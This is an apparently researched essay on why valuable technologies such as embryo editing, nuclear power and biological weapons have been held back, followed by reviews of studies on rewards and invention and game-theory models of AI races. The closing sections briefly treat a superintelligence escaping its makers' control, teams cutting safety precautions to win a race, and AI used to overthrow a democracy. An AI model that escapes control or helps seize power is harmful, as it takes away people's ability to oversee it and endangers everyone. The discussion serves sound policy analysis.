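Editing the genes of an embryo changes every cell of the resulting child, and the child can pass the change on. By 2015 scientists broadly agreed that it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy before they knew it was safe and society had accepted it. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He said his changes to a gene called CCR5 would reduce their risk of HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and many countries reinforced their bans, according to DevX. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice, and he spent three years in prison, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

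One determined scientist could therefore break the norm. The public found out because he announced it, presumably hoping for fame. A clinic that wanted only fees could have kept it secret, because an edited baby looks like any other. As far as the public knows, however, nobody has started another edited pregnancy since his conviction.

Commercial interest has returned. Undark (2026) reports that by 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering embryo editing for use in pregnancies, although Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. Preventive's backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that American regulators are barred from reviewing a trial of embryo editing in pregnancies, so Preventive has been looking for a site abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. The company says it is still doing preclinical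 research.

Professional bodies have mostly continued to oppose heritable human genome editing. Three societies and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) cite lack of medical need as one reason to wait at least ten years. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one, so editing would help relatively few of them, which reduces the incentive to develop it.

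### Biological weapons

States that joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield, and a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. The United States also had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer states could make.

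The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but could not prove it, because the convention provided for no inspections. They learned much more in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

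The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so the reasoning that persuaded Nixon should have applied equally in Moscow. According to defectors, many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. As with the missile gap, a false belief about a rival helped keep the work going, and the secrecy that hid Soviet cheating also made it hard for either side to prove that it was complying.

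### Conditions that recur

The table sets out the circumstances of each case.

| Technology | Who could do it | Would others notice? | Gain to whoever decided | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries | Yes, at full scale | Modest so far | Scientists' disapproval |
| Nuclear power | Many governments | Yes | Modest, with substitutes | Public fear and costly rules |
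| Challenge trials | Drug companies, laboratories | Yes | Uncertain | Ethics boards |
| Heritable editing | Many laboratories | Often not | Slow, with substitutes | Professional norms and criminal law |
| Biological weapons | Many states | Often not | Small for nuclear powers | A treaty without inspections |

The most consistent feature of these cases is that the decision-maker stood to gain little. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from the three AI Impacts studies. He says the biggest reason to question them is doubt about who could have captured the value. For instance, he is unsure that Pfizer would have sold many more vaccines if it had started two months earlier. He thinks the temptation in these cases might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

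Restraints held where violations were hard to hide. Nobody can build a reactor in secret and sell the electricity, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme and He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment both went undetected at first. Restraint is also easier when few actors have the capability, but this is neither necessary nor sufficient. Many laboratories could edit an embryo, yet hardly any have tried to start a pregnancy with an edited one, while a single powerful government was enough to break the Biological Weapons Convention.

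Professional norms seem to work best while a field is small, as in geoengineering, where researchers depended on a few journals and funders. Public reaction matters more once a technology is in use, and it is hard to predict. Korzekwa notes that many people took Chernobyl as an argument against having any reactors, though it could have been an argument for building better ones. He also can't tell how much opposition such disasters cause, and how much comes from people who cite them but have other reasons for opposing the technology.

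Liability, in the broad sense of who pays or takes the blame when something goes wrong, affects both the people who do the work and those who approve it. He Jiankui went to prison, and an ethics board that allows a fatal trial can expect a scandal. But officials who forbid something useful rarely suffer for it. They therefore have a reason to refuse whatever the size of the benefits, which may be why their refusals can persist even when the benefits are very large.

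Restraint can also make a technology less tempting over time. Reactor costs fell steadily until around 1970 as the industry built more of them. When construction slowed, the industry learned more slowly how to cut costs, and nuclear power remained too expensive to attract many new builders.

### Were these technologies only delayed?

The best-known recent reply is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They argue that bans can delay a technology but cannot prevent it if it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, and that the real test is nuclear weapons, which several countries built because nothing else could replace them. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample,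 but say it would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage.

Their account of nuclear power is largely right. France did build the reactors, and America gave up value equal to about 4 per cent of its spending on electricity. Demand may also revive the industry. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry for the Benefit of AI*, which opposes the revival, attributes it almost entirely to AI companies' need for power. Still, Italy has gone more than 35 years without a nuclear plant, a long delay for a technology that neighbouring France had already mastered.

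It is too early to judge geoengineering. Cutting emissions is a much more expensive substitute, so a cheap alternative can't explain why nobody has deployed geoengineering. But the damage from warming is still growing, and a government can wait to act until the damage is worse. Korzekwa is therefore not surprised by the lack of deployment so far. He finds the lack of research harder to explain, since a country that expected to need geoengineering in 2050 would want to know beforehand whether it worked.

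The reply fails for challenge trials because their only advantage is speed, so a delay loses the whole benefit. Any gain to society would also have been large and immediate, the kind that Barnett and colleagues say people cannot resist. But the companies had a good substitute in ordinary trials, which took only about two months longer.

Heritable editing resembles cloning. Eight years have passed since He's experiment, and even a successful programme would take a generation to produce adults with any advantage. The start-ups of 2025 are some evidence that the restraint is temporary. Biological weapons fit the reply best, because the Soviet Union wanted them and built them within a few years of promising not to. Yet most states have apparently kept the promise for half a century, and the weapons never gave the Soviet Union a visible military advantage.

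None of these cases is a clear example of people giving up something quick, hugely profitable to themselves and impossible to replace, which is a point in favour of Barnett and colleagues. But the history of nuclear weapons, the test they chose, is mixed. Some states built the bomb, but most of those that considered it did not. Most of the programmes that Maas counts came to nothing, though some of those states could rely on a nuclear-armed ally.

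The reply also has a logical weakness. Luke Drago, who runs a company with a rival vision of AI, points out in *Technocalvinism* that Barnett and colleagues start with a claim about technology in general, then narrow it to technologies with decisive advantages. Whenever a technology isn't built, Barnett and colleagues can say that its advantage wasn't decisive. To make the claim testable, they would have to say beforehand how large and how quick an advantage must be to count as decisive. Even if every ban merely causes a delay, that still refutes any forecast of speed based only on the reward. Grace gives an example of a delay that nobody was trying to cause. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

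### How AI compares

AI does not meet the most consistent condition for holding a technology back, because its gains are large and quick, and private companies can keep some of them. A commenter on the forum post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* observes that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, far sooner than the owner of a reactor. Maas writes that the technologies that states abandoned often took a long time to develop, with nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each version while they work on the next.

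Few actors can build frontier AI, at least for now, which makes restraint easier. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI needs a lot of computing power from a very specific supply chain. A government could therefore restrict the chips. But he worries about secret violations and about research on better algorithms, which is hard to monitor and might let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

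AI development is only partly visible. A large data centre is as conspicuous as a reactor, but Korzekwa notes that one training a new AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Rules might also have to cover research as well as finished products. A comment on a forum copy of his post, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, suggests drug development as a better model than nuclear power because drug regulators supervise both.

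A taboo on AI like the early one on geoengineering would be very hard to establish now that so many people have built careers in it. Public fear might do more, particularly after a serious accident, but nobody can count on a survivable accident that is frightening enough to change policy. AI also has nothing like the ethics boards. Carlsmith would like companies to have to convince a neutral third party that a dangerous system is safe before they proceed, which he says is vastly more than they have to do today.

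Organisations often give up on particular AI systems. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed the literature, a database of incidents and a survey of practitioners, and found that the reasons often have little to do with ethics and include poor data, high costs, legal worries and lack of customer demand. Such failures can slow AI down or redirect it, but they are weak evidence that a company would give up a system that worked and made money.

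Restraint could be easier with AI than in any of the older cases, because a superintelligence that escaped control might kill its makers too, whereas Heninger's cases involve harm to other people. Grace argues that if the makers believed this, they would have no more incentive to build it than to build a useless machine. The incentive therefore depends on how dangerous they believe it is, and they disagree about that.

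AI might also need stricter restraint than nuclear power. Two nuclear plants produce roughly twice the waste of one, so a country that refuses to build any reduces the total even if its neighbour carries on. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, restraint as patchy as that on nuclear power would not be enough, because one country could go ahead, as France did with nuclear plants, and build the system that the others had refused to build.

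## Statistical studies of whether rewards steer and speed invention

Economists can study how rewards affect invention by comparing many products, diseases or places. Such comparisons are closer to an experiment than a single case like the railway mania, which nobody can rerun with half the expected profit to see how many miles of line investors would still have built.

Even with good data, it is hard to tell whether rewards cause inventions. Companies sell many heart drugs and earn a lot from them. The money may have attracted the research, but good drugs may equally have created the market, since people don't keep paying for treatments that fail. Or a discovery about the heart may have led to both the research and the market. Researchers therefore look for a change in the reward that inventors did not cause and that is unrelated to the science. If invention then increases where the reward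 rose and not elsewhere, the reward probably caused the increase.

Such changes are rare. Moser (2015) points out in *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation* that lobbying influences policies meant to encourage innovation, so a modern change in patent law may result from what companies are already inventing. Economists have therefore had to look for accidents of demography, politics and war.

### Drugs for an ageing population

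Between 1970 and 2000 the American baby boomers, the large generation born after the Second World War, moved from youth into middle age. The market grew for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank for drugs that young people take. Because no drug company had caused this shift, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used it in *Market Size in Innovation* to test whether a bigger market draws more new drugs.

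They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories, such as antibiotics and contraceptives, and used surveys from 1996–98 to find how much people of each age spent on each category. They then held these spending patterns fixed, so that a category's potential market could change only when the number or income of people at each age changed. They compared these markets with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in each five-year period. The approvals included 2,203 drugs that were not copies of existing ones, and 442 of these had an active ingredient new to the United States.

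Economists measure such a response by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. Acemoglu and Linn estimated an elasticity of about 4, meaning that a 1 per cent larger potential market led to roughly 4 per cent more new drugs. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 1.6 to 6.

Acemoglu and Linn illustrate this with an average drug category, which gained about ten new drugs every five years. If its potential market grows by 2.5 per cent, the number of new drugs rises by 4 × 2.5 = 10 per cent, or one extra drug. An average category had sales of about $3.9 billion in 1999, so 2.5 per cent is $97.5 million a year, or roughly $1.5 billion over the 15 years that a typical drug lasts. Bringing a drug to market cost about $800 million, so a company could plausibly find the extra drug worth developing, though Acemoglu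 and Linn call the calculation very rough.

The elasticity of 4 is relative to the potential market. When the potential market grew by 1 per cent, actual use of the drugs grew by about 4 per cent, because each person was also taking more of them, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual use. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, measured the market by what patients, insurers and governments were willing to spend, and found an elasticity of about 0.25. At that rate, a category would need a market 40 per cent larger to gain 10 per cent more new drugs. Both studies found that larger markets attract more new drugs, but the effect in the first, measured against actual use, was about four times as strong.

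Acemoglu and Linn's main result also lost statistical significance when they either left out antibiotics or allowed each broad class of drugs its own steady trend. They found that drug patents were linked to the size of the combined market of the rich countries, but not to the size of the American market. They describe the weaker results for patents as a puzzle.

Their method also removes anything that affected all drugs in the same period, so it measures how companies divided their research between diseases and provides little information about how much research they did in total. Without this adjustment, the elasticity fell from 3.8 to 0.22. The lower figure is hard to interpret because other things changed over those thirty years, but Acemoglu and Linn warn that total research may respond quite differently from its division between diseases.

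Acemoglu and Linn also tested whether the wish to save lives drew researchers to a disease. If it did, more drugs should have appeared for diseases that killed many people young. They added up the years of life that the diseases in each drug category took from people under 65. This total had no detectable effect on the number of new drugs, and the effect of market size remained. The measure is crude, because it ignores everyone who died after 65, and many drugs treat conditions that don't kill anybody. Still, the result gives no sign that companies chose diseases by the years of life at stake rather than by the size of the market.

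Acemoglu and Linn's model also explains when a reward should matter at all. In simplified form,

rate of new drugs = δ × π − r, or zero if that is negative,

where δ is the number of inventions that a dollar of research yields on average, π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, and r is the interest rate. Suppose that a billion dollars of research yields one new drug, the profit is $200 million a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The rate is then 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 drugs a year, or one about every seven years. Doubling the profit raises it to 0.35, or one about every three years. But if research is ten times less productive, the sum is 0.02 − 0.05, so nobody bothers, and doubling the profit changes nothing. For an alchemist trying to make gold in a furnace, δ was zero, and no prince could have offered enough.

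A larger market might also raise δ by funding the basic science that drugs come from. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) tested this using Medicare Part D, which extended drug insurance to older Americans in 2006 and so made their illnesses more profitable to treat. It found no causal effect on biomedical research over the following decade. Demand seems to influence which drugs companies develop, but not the scientific research they draw on.

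### Patents and the choice of field

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to an invention for some years, in return for publishing how it works. It is the main reward governments offer for invention, so a country without patents might be expected to invent little. In the mid-nineteenth century, Switzerland and Denmark had no patent laws, and the Netherlands abolished its own in 1869 for political reasons. In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, Moser (2003) compared what these and other countries exhibited at the world's fairs in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. The published version, Moser (2005), covers nearly 15,000 innovations.

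The fairs' catalogues list both patented and unpatented inventions, and national committees had already rejected more than two-thirds of applicants. In 1851, Switzerland sent twice as many exhibits per head as the other European countries and won more than its share of prizes. Even in Britain, which had a patent system, only 11 per cent of exhibits were patented.

Patents did seem to affect what people invented. In 1851, scientific instruments made up a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patent laws, compared with at most a seventh from elsewhere. The countries without patent laws also showed relatively little machinery. After the Netherlands abolished patents, food processing rose from 11 to 37 per cent of Dutch exhibits. Moser argues that inventors without patents chose fields where they could keep a secret. A rival could buy a machine and take it apart, but could not easily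 work out a recipe from the finished food.

The Dutch case is better evidence than the Swiss one because it compares one country at two times, while Switzerland might have had many skilled instrument makers under any law. But the Dutch case rests on one small country and two fairs on different continents, and the Dutch may have sent different goods to Philadelphia for reasons other than the law.

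Donges and Selgert (2021) reach a different conclusion about the number of inventions. German states had different patent laws until 1877, and the number of exhibits at world's fairs rose significantly after states adopted Prussia's law. But they attribute the rise to more competition and a freer spread of knowledge, neither of which is a larger reward for each inventor.

A larger reward did increase the output of Italian opera. Italian states that came under French influence by 1801 adopted France's copyright laws, while those that came under it after 1804 did not, so whether composers had copyright depended on the timing of Napoleon's victories. According to Moser, who studied this with Michela Giorcelli, composers with copyright wrote substantially more operas, and better ones. Making copyright last longer had no visible effect. Composers already knew how to write operas, so a reward could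 increase output without anyone having to discover anything.

### Cancer trials that finish sooner

The wish for long life ought to show most strongly in cancer research. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined the choices companies and public bodies made about which cancer patients to help.

To win approval for a cancer drug, a company must usually show that patients who take it live longer. This can be shown quickly if most patients die within a year or two, but takes much longer if most survive for ten years. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, one enrolled men whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body and took three years, while the other enrolled men whose cancer had not spread and took 18 years. A company paid for the three-year trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one.

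Long trials also use up patent protection. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file when they discover a drug. If a trial began on the day of filing, a three-year trial would leave 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial would leave two, before any extension. Managers may also dislike waiting for other reasons, and Budish and colleagues could not tell which cause mattered more.

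The study counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients with widespread cancer, about 10 per cent of whom survived for five years. About 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70 per cent of whom survived that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials.

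Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers had fewer trials because results took longer or because scientists had fewer ideas for treating them. They looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, where regulators often accept blood-cell counts as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait for patients to die. Among these cancers, those with better survival did not have fewer trials. When patients died quickly and the shortcut saved little time, blood cancers had no more trials than other cancers, which suggests that they aren't simply easier to study. The delay is therefore the most likely reason early cancers had fewer trials.

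A preference for short trials does not prove there is a problem, because a sensible government would also prefer quick results, other things being equal. But companies avoided long trials more strongly than public funders did, although about half the trials in the data did not name a sponsor. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either a shortcut like the blood count or public money.

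Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays. This figure is only a rough guide, because it assumes that other cancers would respond to shorter trials as blood cancers did. The underlying pattern is easier to trust, and it separates motive from incentive unusually well. People with early cancer presumably want to live as much as anyone, and many of them have more years to gain, but companies did less for them because getting paid would have taken too long.

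### Wartime money and the pace of research

How quickly more money will solve a problem is a separate question from which problems attract research. Wartime spending is useful for studying it, because war can raise research budgets suddenly for reasons that have little to do with commercial demand. Between 1940 and 1945 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, an American wartime agency, signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices (Gross and Sampat 2023, *America, Jump-Started*). At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

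Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of wartime radar research. They compared clusters that had received a lot of the money with clusters that had received none. Patenting in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the war. By 1970, a quarter of a century after the agency had closed, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

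Later government funding helped these clusters, but their growth did not depend on it. Other firms moved in or started up nearby, and inventors seem to have learned from one another, so the growth did not come mainly from the companies and inventors who had done the war work. American invention as a whole also shifted towards electronics and communications. A few years of military spending therefore changed the direction of civilian technology for decades, in ways that few of the people who approved the contracts could have foreseen.

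The evidence on speed is less direct. Patent counts don't measure the quality of inventions, and a company that moves to a funded county raises the count there while lowering it elsewhere. Gross and Sampat partly address the relocation problem by showing that American patenting in the funded technologies pulled sharply ahead of foreign patenting. But the war had wrecked much of Europe and Japan, which must have held back their inventors.

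The agency also had good starting points. When it helped put penicillin into mass production, for example, Fleming's discovery was more than a decade old and others had already begun turning it into a drug. The agency's money shortened the time from a known effect to a usable product, much as Groves's factories did for the atomic bomb. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, a separate paper by Gross and Sampat, cautions that there are limits to generalising from that war to other problems.

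### The rising cost of better chips

For about half a century, chip companies doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures the research effort behind this pattern. It divides the industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. By the 2010s, each doubling required about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

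The effort needed for the same progress rose 18-fold over roughly 43 years, or about 7 per cent a year, which means it doubled about every ten years. If the industry had kept its 1970s workforce and research had still become 18 times less productive, progress that once took two years would now take 18 × 2 = 36 years. That estimate is too pessimistic, because fewer researchers would have used up the easy improvements more slowly. The figure of 18 may also be too high, since some of the spending went on other improvements, such as lower power use.

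The steady pace of Moore's law thus depended on a steadily growing reward. Customers kept buying better computers, and the companies spent the proceeds on the additional research needed to maintain that pace. Bloom and his colleagues also found falling research productivity in crops and medicine, and estimated that it halves about every 13 years across the American economy. On this evidence, doubling the money spent on research will usually bring less than twice the progress.

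### What scientists want and what innovators keep

All these studies measure incentives, but learning about motives requires asking the inventors. *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), by Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen, used a survey of more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates who worked in American companies. Respondents rated how important various features of a job were to them and reported how many patents they had applied for.

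People who cared more about intellectual challenge, independence or money tended to have more patent applications, while those who cared more about job security or responsibility tended to have fewer. People who worked longer hours also tended to have more, but hours did not explain most of the differences between people with different motives. Those who valued a challenge seem to have worked differently rather than just longer, perhaps by choosing harder problems.

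Money matters to industrial scientists, but so do curiosity and the freedom to follow it. The survey cannot show that a motive causes patents, because inventors may come to enjoy challenges after they succeed. It also asked what people wanted from a job, not from a technology, so a chemist who hoped to live to 120 might well have given the same answers as one who hoped to pay off a mortgage.

William Nordhaus estimated that companies that employ inventors earn 3.7 per cent of an invention's value. He compared productivity with profits across American business and found that when better methods cut costs, prices fell almost as much. If the companies had kept most of the gains, profits would have risen along with productivity.

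A small share of an invention's value can still be a strong incentive if the invention is valuable enough. Suppose a drug costs $800 million to develop and the company keeps 3.7 per cent of its value to the public. If the drug is worth $100 billion, the company earns $3.7 billion and goes ahead. If it is worth $10 billion, the company would earn only $370 million, so it drops the drug, although the public would have gained more than twelve times the cost. Patented drugs probably earn their makers much more than the average share, but the same gap between private and public value leaves many useful inventions unmade.

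### What carries over to AI

The evidence that rewards steer effort probably applies to AI companies, which also choose between many possible products. If the cancer trials are a guide, they are likely to prefer both well-paid work and tasks where they can show success quickly. A company can learn within minutes whether a program passes its tests, but it might need years to show that a new way of teaching children to read is better.

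The same preference could limit what AI does for long life. An AI system might suggest a hundred anti-ageing drugs in a week, but a company would still have to show that healthy people who took one lived longer, which could take longer than the drug's patent lasted. Regulators could shorten the trials by accepting a reliable early sign of slower ageing, as they accept blood counts in leukaemia. Without that or public money, even companies whose founders want to extend life would have a reason to work on something else.

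Like Moser's inventors without patents, an AI company can protect its invention through secrecy, by keeping the model on its own computers and selling only the answers. This should make companies favour services they can run themselves over products that a rival could buy and copy.

The lesson about speed is less certain. Chip research suggests that each improvement will need more effort than the last, so a constant pace would require constantly growing budgets. AI companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on computing power, which could hide diminishing returns for as long as investors are willing to pay. But if AI systems did a large part of AI research, the supply of researchers could grow as quickly as the supply of chips, and total research effort might grow faster than the difficulty. The chip figures can't settle whether this would happen, because Bloom and his colleagues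 measured human researchers.

A study of AI as careful as the one on drugs would need a complete list of projects, including failures, and a change in demand that progress in AI had not caused. The recent growth in spending does not qualify, because investors were responding partly to systems that already worked. A sudden increase in military funding or a change in the law might qualify, if the companies had not lobbied for it.

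Even a perfect study of this kind would measure how people respond to rewards when they have some idea how to earn them. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, it would estimate the effect of profits (π) where the productivity of research spending (δ) is clearly above zero. Nobody knows δ for superintelligence or for a drug that stops ageing, and a forecaster cannot infer it from the size of the reward.

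## Game-theory models of technology races

How much a competitor should spend on a race depends on how much its rivals spend, and vice versa. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on one another. A game theorist assumes what each competitor wants and then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. Models that assume the same desire can predict an intense race or no race at all, depending on their other assumptions.

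### A contest for a prize

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A company that spends $3 billion of the $10 billion total has a 30 per cent chance. Losers do not get their money back. Corchón (2007), in *The theory of contests*, traces such models to the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied people spending money to win political favours.

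If one rival spends x and the others together spend y, its expected profit is

V × x/(x + y) − x.

It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

V × y/(x + y)² = 1.

Equal rivals all spend the same amount, so y = (n − 1)x and x + y = nx. Substituting these gives

x = V(n − 1)/n² for each rival, and V(n − 1)/n in total.

Two rivals competing for a $100 billion prize spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion together, and each can expect a profit of $25 billion. Five rivals spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion together, and each can expect a profit of only $4 billion. If the prize doubles to $200 billion, all of these figures double.

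Rivals waste more of the prize when the outcome depends more strongly on spending. Corchón gives a general formula for this effect. If a company that spends twice as much as its rival is four times as likely as the rival to win, instead of twice as likely, two rivals spend $50 billion each on the $100 billion prize. Their expected profit is then zero, which agrees with a formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021).

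The analysis so far leaves out time. To predict speed, suppose that every $1 billion spent at the start raises the annual chance of a breakthrough by 0.2 percentage points. Two rivals spending a combined $50 billion then have a 10 per cent chance a year between them, and wait ten years on average. Five rivals spending a combined $80 billion wait just over six years. If the prize doubles, the two rivals spend $100 billion, which halves their average wait to five years.

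In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), the economist Glenn Loury found that with more firms in the race, each spends less but the first invention comes sooner, as long as the other firms cut back only a little when one firm spends more.

The simple relation between prize and speed assumes that money buys progress at a constant rate. If twice the effort instead costs four times as much, as it might if the best researchers are scarce, doubling the prize multiplies effort by only the square root of 2, an increase of about 41 per cent, and a ten-year wait falls to about seven years. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) studies contests with many competitors and some luck in the result. It finds that when costs rise in this way, competitors spend a growing share of the prize as it gets larger, and eventually spend more than all the winners receive.

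The contest formula also assumes that somebody will win. If each $1 billion bought only a hundredth as much progress, the average wait would be a thousand years, but the formula would still predict that the two rivals spend $50 billion, because it treats a distant prize as worth as much as an immediate one. A forecaster would already have to know how productive the spending was, as with Acemoglu and Linn's model of drug research.

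### Going faster by being less careful

A team can also get ahead by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which each team chooses only how much precaution to take.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

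Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors think this is close to the real position in AI, because people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Every team then chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than watching a rival win, so the team gains d × s × e/μ. It loses d/n, because its AI becomes more dangerous by d and it wins one time in n. The gain equals the loss when

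s = μ/(e × n),

or the team chooses complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With more rivals or more enmity, everybody is less careful. When capability varies more between teams (a higher μ), cutting corners gains less and they are more careful.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety, s, depends on its lead, L, and on the enmity between the teams, e. To overtake, the second team must be less safe than the leader by at least L, so its project would succeed with probability s − L at best. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The two options are equally good when s = L/e, which is the safest the leader can be without tempting the second team to overtake. With complete enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader is 30 per cent safe. If enmity falls by half, the same lead allows 60 per cent.

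The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning, and a leader that can see a close rival has to take risks to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

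The model does not show that governments should know less about each other, because it leaves out false beliefs. A team in the model either knows a rival's capability or does not, whereas American forecasters were wrong about the missile gap. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. But some AI safety work makes a product more useful, for instance by making it follow instructions more reliably, and a company might do that work even in a fierce race.

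The size of the prize has no effect in this model, because success counts as 1 however much it is worth. The outcome does depend on enmity, the share of that value a team loses when another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Governments could also decide not to race. Each government's choice depends on how it ranks four outcomes: neither country races, both race, only its own country races, or only the other does. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the value to country A and the second is the value to country B.

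In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome is to race alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these numbers to represent the views of people who favour racing:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, so A races. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so A still races. The same reasoning applies to B, so both countries race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

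In a trust dilemma, both countries like joint restraint best. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind, with numbers such as these:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now a country that expects the other to hold back will also hold back, since a payoff of 10 is better than 2. If it expects the other to race, it will race too, since 1 is better than 0. Both countries holding back and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

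Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that advocates of racing make, and argue that these undermine the case for a race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and put survival first. If both are true, a rival that saw the United States getting close would have reason to attack its data centres. An AI able to defeat any army would also cause a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it. It could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very suddenly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own democracy. A country would therefore gain much less from racing alone than from joint restraint.

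A simple formula gives the trust that restraint requires. Suppose a country thinks the other will hold back with probability q. Let G be what it gains by holding back rather than racing when the other holds back, and let H be the harm from holding back rather than racing when the other races. Restraint is the better choice if

q > H/(G + H).

In the table above, G is 10 − 2 = 8 and H is 1 − 0 = 1, so a country needs very little trust to hold back. It should do so if it is more than about 11 per cent sure that the other will too. If a government put its loss from being left behind at 100 instead of 1, it would have to be about 93 per cent sure. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but in practice the two countries would probably race.

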